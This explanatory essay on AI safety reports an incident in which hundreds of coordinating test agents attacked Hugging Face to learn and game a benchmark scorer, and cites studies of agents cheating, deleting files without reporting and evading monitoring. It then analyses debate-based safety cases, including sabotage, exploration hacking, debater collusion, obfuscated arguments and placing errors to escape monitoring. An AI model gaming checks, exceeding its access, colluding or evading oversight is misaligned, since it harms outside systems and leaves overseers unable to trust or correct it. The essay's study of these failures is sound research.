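In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that they exchanged.

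The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof for an automated scorer to check. The benchmark's designers intended every target to be breakable that way, but they estimate that 30% to 40% are not. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

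METR infers that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. These counts are uncertain because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives and did not check the results in detail. About 5% of the agents involved were running on that same model, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account of the agents.

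The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the data in the permitted way. OpenAI had not implemented that check.

The agents' decisions were not independent. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and those that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but give the others information. A safety argument that no agent gains from misbehaving alone would not have covered agents that acted together.

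METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some of those decided that reporting wasn't their task, much like the programmers in the sepsis teams.

The agents' own messages turned an ordinary test into an adversarial environment, though nobody seems to have intended to make it hostile to their good behaviour. The exercise was about attacking software, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off some cybersecurity safeguards for it, but the instructions limited each agent to one weakness in one target. OpenAI wrote those instructions in advance, so they were oblivious inputs. Once the agents could communicate, they also received adaptive inputs, which were requests and assignments that other agents wrote in response to earlier messages, often to get help with cheating.

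The agents' intentions made little difference to Hugging Face. Hundreds of them were searching its systems for weaknesses, so it needed protection against an attacker.

### What a per-run cheating rate measures

Published cheating rates usually describe one agent at a time. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using and did not report it.

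The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from its tests, reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows what the rate would imply for 256 independent agents.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected cheaters among 256 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 10 |
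| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 48 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 130 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 161 |

An average over scenarios can hide a strong correlation between failures. A model would have an average cheating rate of about 4% if it cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario, or if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, 256 copies of the model working on tasks like that one scenario would all cheat.

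Records of real use have more realistic inputs, but they also usually count each session separately. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%. Even the July incident would look small as a per-run rate. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face.

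A per-run cheating rate also doesn't measure how readily a model copies other agents. Even at a rate of 0.8%, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 256 independent agents cheats, so it matters a great deal whether the others copy it. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's tests, but it never copied an accepted cheat in Vaid's tests. Vaid did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, so a developer can't tell from these results which of the two would be safer in a team.

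To support a claim about teams, a developer has to count each team as one trial and give it the kind of shared records and tools it would have in deployment. If 59 separate teams of 256 agents worked without a large outbreak of cheating, the developer could say with 95% confidence that outbreaks occur in fewer than about 5% of such teams. That test would take 15,104 agent runs. If the same number of independent single-agent runs showed no cheating, the developer could say with the same confidence that a single agent cheats in fewer than about 0.02% of runs.

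## A safety case built on debate: an average error rate and low stakes

Testing whole teams can show that outbreaks of misbehaviour are rare. A developer can also try to arrange a deployment so that a few failures do little harm. In 2021 Paul Christiano called a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions can cause much damage before the developer retrains the system. A coding assistant might work in such a setting if engineers can undo its mistakes. A setting is not low-stakes if the system could seize control of its own training before the next update.

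### Paying for mistakes one at a time

Two numbers describe the setting. The maximum loss $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves as intended from then on. The retraining delay $k$ is the number of decisions it takes before the system has learned from an earlier one. Christiano's goal is that over $T$ decisions the system loses no more, compared with an aligned one, than

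$$O(\rho k\sqrt T).$$

Suppose a decision can cost up to $100 and the delay is 50 decisions. Ignoring the constant, the bound for a million decisions is $5 million, or $5 per decision. For 100 million decisions, it is $50 million, or 50 cents per decision. The bound is useful only if $\rho k$, here $5,000, is small compared with the total amount at stake, because the system can lose that much before any correction takes effect.

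Retraining copes with changing inputs because the system learns from the decisions it faces in deployment. If users start sending a new kind of request that it handles badly, and one round of retraining fixes the problem, the change costs at most $5,000. Twenty such changes cost at most $100,000, whether or not anyone foresaw them. The developer therefore doesn't have to argue that deployment will resemble the original training data.

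The proof charges each loss to a single decision. With two decisions, let $V_0$ be the value if an aligned system makes both, $V_1$ the value if the real system makes the first and an aligned one the second, and $V_2$ the value if the real system makes both. Then

$$V_0-V_2=(V_0-V_1)+(V_1-V_2),$$

and each bracket is the cost of one decision, which is at most $\rho$. With $T$ decisions, the corresponding sum is the regret of an online learner. Stochastic gradient descent keeps that regret within the target if the loss function is convex, which means that it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck.

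The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss functions are not convex. Christiano argued that a similar bound should hold against the best model that training can find. The developer would then have to show that an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one.

The proof also needs a good objective, meaning a training signal that scores each decision by its real effect. Often nobody can compute such a signal, since it may take years to learn whether a research plan was sound. If the signal rewards the wrong behavior, retraining reinforces it. Christiano warned that a situation could then deteriorate through a thousand small steps that nobody understood.

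### Four claims about a research agent

Debate is one proposal for a better objective. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. The judge may be a person or a model that imitates one. The hope is that people can recognize a flaw they would not have found by themselves.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to prove to base a safety case on debate. The four researchers, all at the UK AI Security Institute, imagine an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours on a question that would take people one or two weeks, then sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger the researchers consider is sabotage, such as faked results. During the run, debates assess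 the agent's actions, and the agent keeps training on the outcomes.

| Key claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the agent close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do better with another strategy | A proof that efficient strategies exist, and evidence that the agent isn't passing up reward | Nobody knows how to get the evidence |
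| At such an equilibrium, the agent errs in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases | A proof about the rules of the debate, and trials with human judges | Judges may make systematic errors |
| In deployment, the error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit $\varepsilon$ | Continued training on debates | The agent might tamper with the training |
| With error rate $\varepsilon$, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage requires | The agent might coordinate its errors |

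Buhl and colleagues don't think a developer could make a strong case this way with current techniques.

Because debate gives an imperfect objective, their version of the regret bound has an extra term:

$$O(\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\varepsilon' T).$$

The first term is the cost of learning, which shrinks per decision as $T$ grows. The second is the cost of the remaining errors, which doesn't shrink per decision. With the figures above and $\varepsilon'=1\%$, these errors can cost $1 per decision indefinitely. At that rate, their total cost exceeds the cost of learning after 25 million decisions.

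In this bound, the error rate $\varepsilon'$ is an average, while the factor $\rho$ is set as if every error did the maximum harm. Buhl and colleagues make this worst-case assumption because nobody can tell which errors the judge will miss. They assume the agent is as misaligned, and as competent at doing harm, as its training allows. The developer therefore doesn't have to predict what an error will do, but still has to consider when errors occur.

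### Three risks with the same error rate

Suppose a run consists of 500 actions, of which 1% are bad on average, and sabotage takes at least 20 bad actions in the same run. If errors are independent, a run contains five bad actions on average, and the chance of 20 or more is

$$\sum_{j=20}^{500}\binom{500}{j}(0.01)^j(0.99)^{500-j}\approx 2.8\times10^{-7},$$

or about one in 3.6 million. At two runs a day, the developer would wait about 5,000 years on average for the first sabotaged run.

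Suppose the agent behaves perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and takes only bad actions in the other. Its error rate is still 1%, but it can sabotage about seven runs a year. An agent that planned its errors could sabotage even more runs by taking exactly 20 bad actions in a quarter of them and none in the rest.

| How the errors fall | Average error rate | Runs with at least 20 bad actions |
|---|---|---|
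| Independently | 1% | 1 in 3.6 million |
| All in one run out of 100 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Exactly 20 in one run out of four | 1% | 1 in 4 |

The last row shows the worst case that the average error rate $\varepsilon$ allows. If a run has $n$ actions and sabotage takes $Z$ bad ones, at most a fraction $n\varepsilon/Z$ of runs can contain enough bad actions for sabotage. To lower this limit to one in a million, the developer would need an average error rate of one in 25 million.

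Buhl and colleagues consider it straightforward to calculate the chance of $Z$ bad actions from the error rate and the number of actions, but this is true only once the developer knows how errors cluster within runs. The regret bound is also a poor fit for sabotage because it adds up the losses from separate decisions. If 19 bad actions do no harm and the 20th ruins the research, an agent that has taken 19 is no longer in a low-stakes setting.

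### What could rule out a wholly bad run

Retraining during the run would help if it were fast enough. If debates catch the agent's bad actions and training corrects its behaviour within 10 actions, a bad streak ends before it reaches 20, but a delay of 50 actions is too long. Training also corrects only what the judge recognizes as bad, and the main risk in the sketch is an agent that misbehaves exactly where the judge can't tell.

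Exploration guarantees are meant to rule out a model that held back during training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries, so a model could avoid being changed by never trying certain strategies, which is called exploration hacking. For example, two debaters might both keep quiet about a type of flaw. Either debater would win more often by pointing it out, so evidence that no untried strategy would earn much more reward is also evidence against such collusion.

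The rarer the bad runs are, the tighter the guarantee must be. If a good action earns one point and a bad action none, an agent that takes only bad actions in one run out of 100 loses only 1% of its possible reward. Evidence that the agent is within 2% of the maximum would not rule out such behavior. The developer would need a tighter overall guarantee or a separate one for each recognizable kind of run.

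Buhl and colleagues have early ideas for obtaining exploration guarantees. One is to train one debater further against a fixed copy of the other and see whether the fixed copy starts to lose. A commenter on the forum version, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, objected that a complete guarantee would be almost as hard as alignment itself, because developers would have to get the model to reveal anything it knew that people could check, even a password that training would never find by chance. The commenter thought developers could handle some cases at some levels of capability, which might be enough for a low-stakes deployment.

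Runs are isolated so that bad actions don't add up across them. Even if every run has only five bad actions, four runs that build on one another have 20. Resetting the datacentre is supposed to prevent this, but the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without contact, because they reason alike. Isolation can also fail, as it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In reply to another comment, one of the sketch's authors called the claim about low stakes its weakest part, partly because an agent might persuade people to relax the arrangements.

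The last safeguard is a checker, a version of the model trained to assess the finished paper. The developer uses the paper only if it passes several debates in a row. If the checker passes a sabotaged paper 10% of the time, five independent checks would all pass it 1 time in 100,000.

However, repeated judgments by one model are far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between copies of the same judge model. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. In the statistical model that the study fitted to these juries, the sabotaged paper would pass all five checks about 9% of the time if the correlation were 0.95, so the four extra checks would achieve almost nothing.

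### Arguments that neither debater can refute

The claim that good debating leads to correct answers depends on the rules. In a recursive debate, a debater splits a claim into subclaims, and the debate continues with one of them until it reaches something a judge can assess directly. If each claim splits into ten subclaims over six levels, the full tree has a million endpoints, and the debate reaches only one. The sketch assumes that judging the whole tree would give mostly true answers, and relies on debate to reach the same answers with much less judging.

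Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described how a dishonest debater can defeat this with an "obfuscated argument". Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes, and the debater claims that it is prime. Both sides can run a quick test that shows the claim is false. To defend it, the debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one range does, but can't tell which without factoring the number, which is infeasible. An opponent who has to pick one range to challenge will probably pick one without a factor and lose.

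*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job. One system, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, but its opponent, the estimator, now only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose one subclaim in ten is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. The prover earns a positive average reward only if it finds a subclaim where it can predict the direction of the estimator's error.

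Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator, with more computing power, that keeps the average reward for wrong answers close to zero. The guarantee is an average over questions, so a false answer can still be rewarded in a single debate. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of $q2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about 10 billion for ten subclaims. The proof's method for constructing the estimator requires the correct answers in advance, so training would have to find one in some other way.

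### Stable arguments

An honest prover needs an argument that doesn't depend on small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable with factor $s$ (their $\rho$, which is unrelated to the loss above) if, at every step, an error probability of at most $\delta$ in each subclaim's answer changes the conclusion with probability at most $s\delta$, however the errors are correlated.

Suppose eight of 12 studies find that a drug works, and each result has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. The majority would disappear only if at least two of the eight were wrong. The expected number of wrong results among them is at most 0.4, so the chance of two or more is at most 20%, which gives $s=4$. A 12-step proof fails if any step is wrong. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the proof fails 60% of the time, so $s=12$.

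A large factor makes it easier for an estimator to reject a true claim. Suppose every step of the 12-step proof is sound, but the estimator gives the proof only a 40% chance of being correct. It can keep its estimates consistent by giving each step 95%, so the prover finds no step where the estimate is off by more than 5 points. In the studies example, an estimator that gave the majority claim only 40% would have to be off by at least 15 points on some study. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as $s^d$ for $d$ levels. For five levels, that is about 1,000 debates with $s=4$ and 250,000 with $s=12$, ignoring constants.

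Yonatan Bilu and Nathan Linial introduced a similar idea in algorithm theory. An input is stable if its best solution stays the best when the numbers change slightly. For instance, the best way to sort towns into delivery districts might stay the best after multiplying each distance by any factor between 1 and 2. A solution that changes with every measurement error is of little practical use, and some problems that are hard in the worst case have fast algorithms for stable inputs. Both definitions restrict the inputs and then allow any errors up to a given size, and in both cases it can be hard to tell whether a real input qualifies.

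Some of these problems have algorithms that either find the best solution or report that the input is unstable, so they never give a wrong answer. Prover-estimator debate also withholds an answer rather than giving a wrong one, though only on average. The limit on a dishonest prover's reward doesn't depend on stability. When an honest prover's only argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it by assigning low probabilities. The prover then gets little reward and the system gives no answer, so the developer misses a true answer.

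That loss could be large. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the method, Barnes argued that the method doesn't solve her original problem. She wanted to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but the new rules reject both if they are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending exact mathematical steps to a proof checker and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

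The theorem about equilibrium does require stability on nearly every question. For $s=4$ and five levels, it guarantees that more than 99% of answers are correct if the prover's arguments are unstable on at most about one question in two million and the prover can determine the answers to its own subclaims almost as reliably. If these conditions fail, the prover's average reward should fall below a known level, which would warn the developer. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem that came from the definition of stability.

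Nobody knows how many practical questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports a claim. However, UK AISI lists judging independence as an open problem, since an AI system could offer many pieces of evidence that look separate but come from one source.

### Early tests

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first test of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning. They used language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages of text. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models didn't clearly learn either. Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that training will find the intended strategies. Their evidence is limited because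 the prover hardly changed during training and its subclaims often had little to do with the original claim. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments.

A simpler form of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to fool it, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticized each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

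The critic could exploit the judge as well. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of failure is probably the default unless developers restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this failure but also kept the critic from explaining complicated flaws.

An error rate of about 25% is far above the 1% in the example and would mean about 125 errors in a run of 500 actions. Hard mathematics problems aren't typical of an agent's actions, and most wrong answers would do no harm. But the sketch counts every incorrect answer as an error and assumes the worst about each, so a developer who wanted to discount the harmless ones would need a separate argument.

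Human judges also benefit from debate, though they remain unreliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements on unfamiliar scientific topics. By design, about half the participants started with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised the share of correct choices from 41% to 58%, while talking to a single AI advocate did not help. A weighted vote among several judges was correct 65% of the time.

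The sketch relies on models that imitate human judges, and the results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps a weak judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

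A prover could exploit even a very accurate judge, because it influences which questions the judge answers. If the judge is wrong about 1% of subclaims and a debate could end at any of 1,000, about ten endpoints would produce a wrong verdict. A prover that knew the judge's biases could steer the debate to one of those ten. Random errors should average out over training, but biases don't. UK AISI is looking for rules under which a debate would end with a result of "uncertain" if changing a small, unknown fraction of the human answers could reverse the outcome.

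Exploration hacking is also possible in practice, at least for models trained to do it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to hold back during reinforcement learning. The models successfully resisted that training, although monitoring exposed these simple cases.

### When one action is enough

The argument fails if a single action can cause a disaster. With an error rate of 1%, a run of 500 actions has a 99.3% chance of including at least one bad one. To cut that chance to one in a million, the developer would need an error rate of two in a billion. Retraining would come too late to prevent the damage. An agent that behaved well only while it expected correction could cause a disaster before anyone corrected it.

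Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the sketch. In one, the agent proposes many candidate actions, and debates assess them before it carries one out. As with the flight programs that vote on each output, extra candidates add little safety if they tend to fail in the same situations. Buhl and colleagues expect this method to help keep the error rate stable, but not to make a high-stakes deployment safe by itself.

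They also suggest reusing the evidence from training. A method developed to prevent exploration hacking, by finding the circumstances in which a model would misbehave, could also produce training data that closely resembles deployment. They add that a proven limit on the error rate should make full alignment more plausible, and that people may be less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones, so the remaining errors might not matter much.

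That hope is reasonable for accidental errors but not for errors that an agent chooses. In its research agenda, UK AISI warns that learning theory usually treats failures as randomly distributed, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might control where they fall. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, errs in only one, and could disable its own monitoring at one point. A random error would have a one-in-a-million chance of falling there. An agent that wanted to escape monitoring would make its one error at that point, and its error rate would be the same.

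UK AISI hopes to prevent such choices with a method it calls unexploitable search. When many answers satisfy a request equally well, the model would have to choose among them at random, so it couldn't favour those that serve a hidden purpose. Researchers have proposed training methods to test, but they have not yet formally defined the goal.
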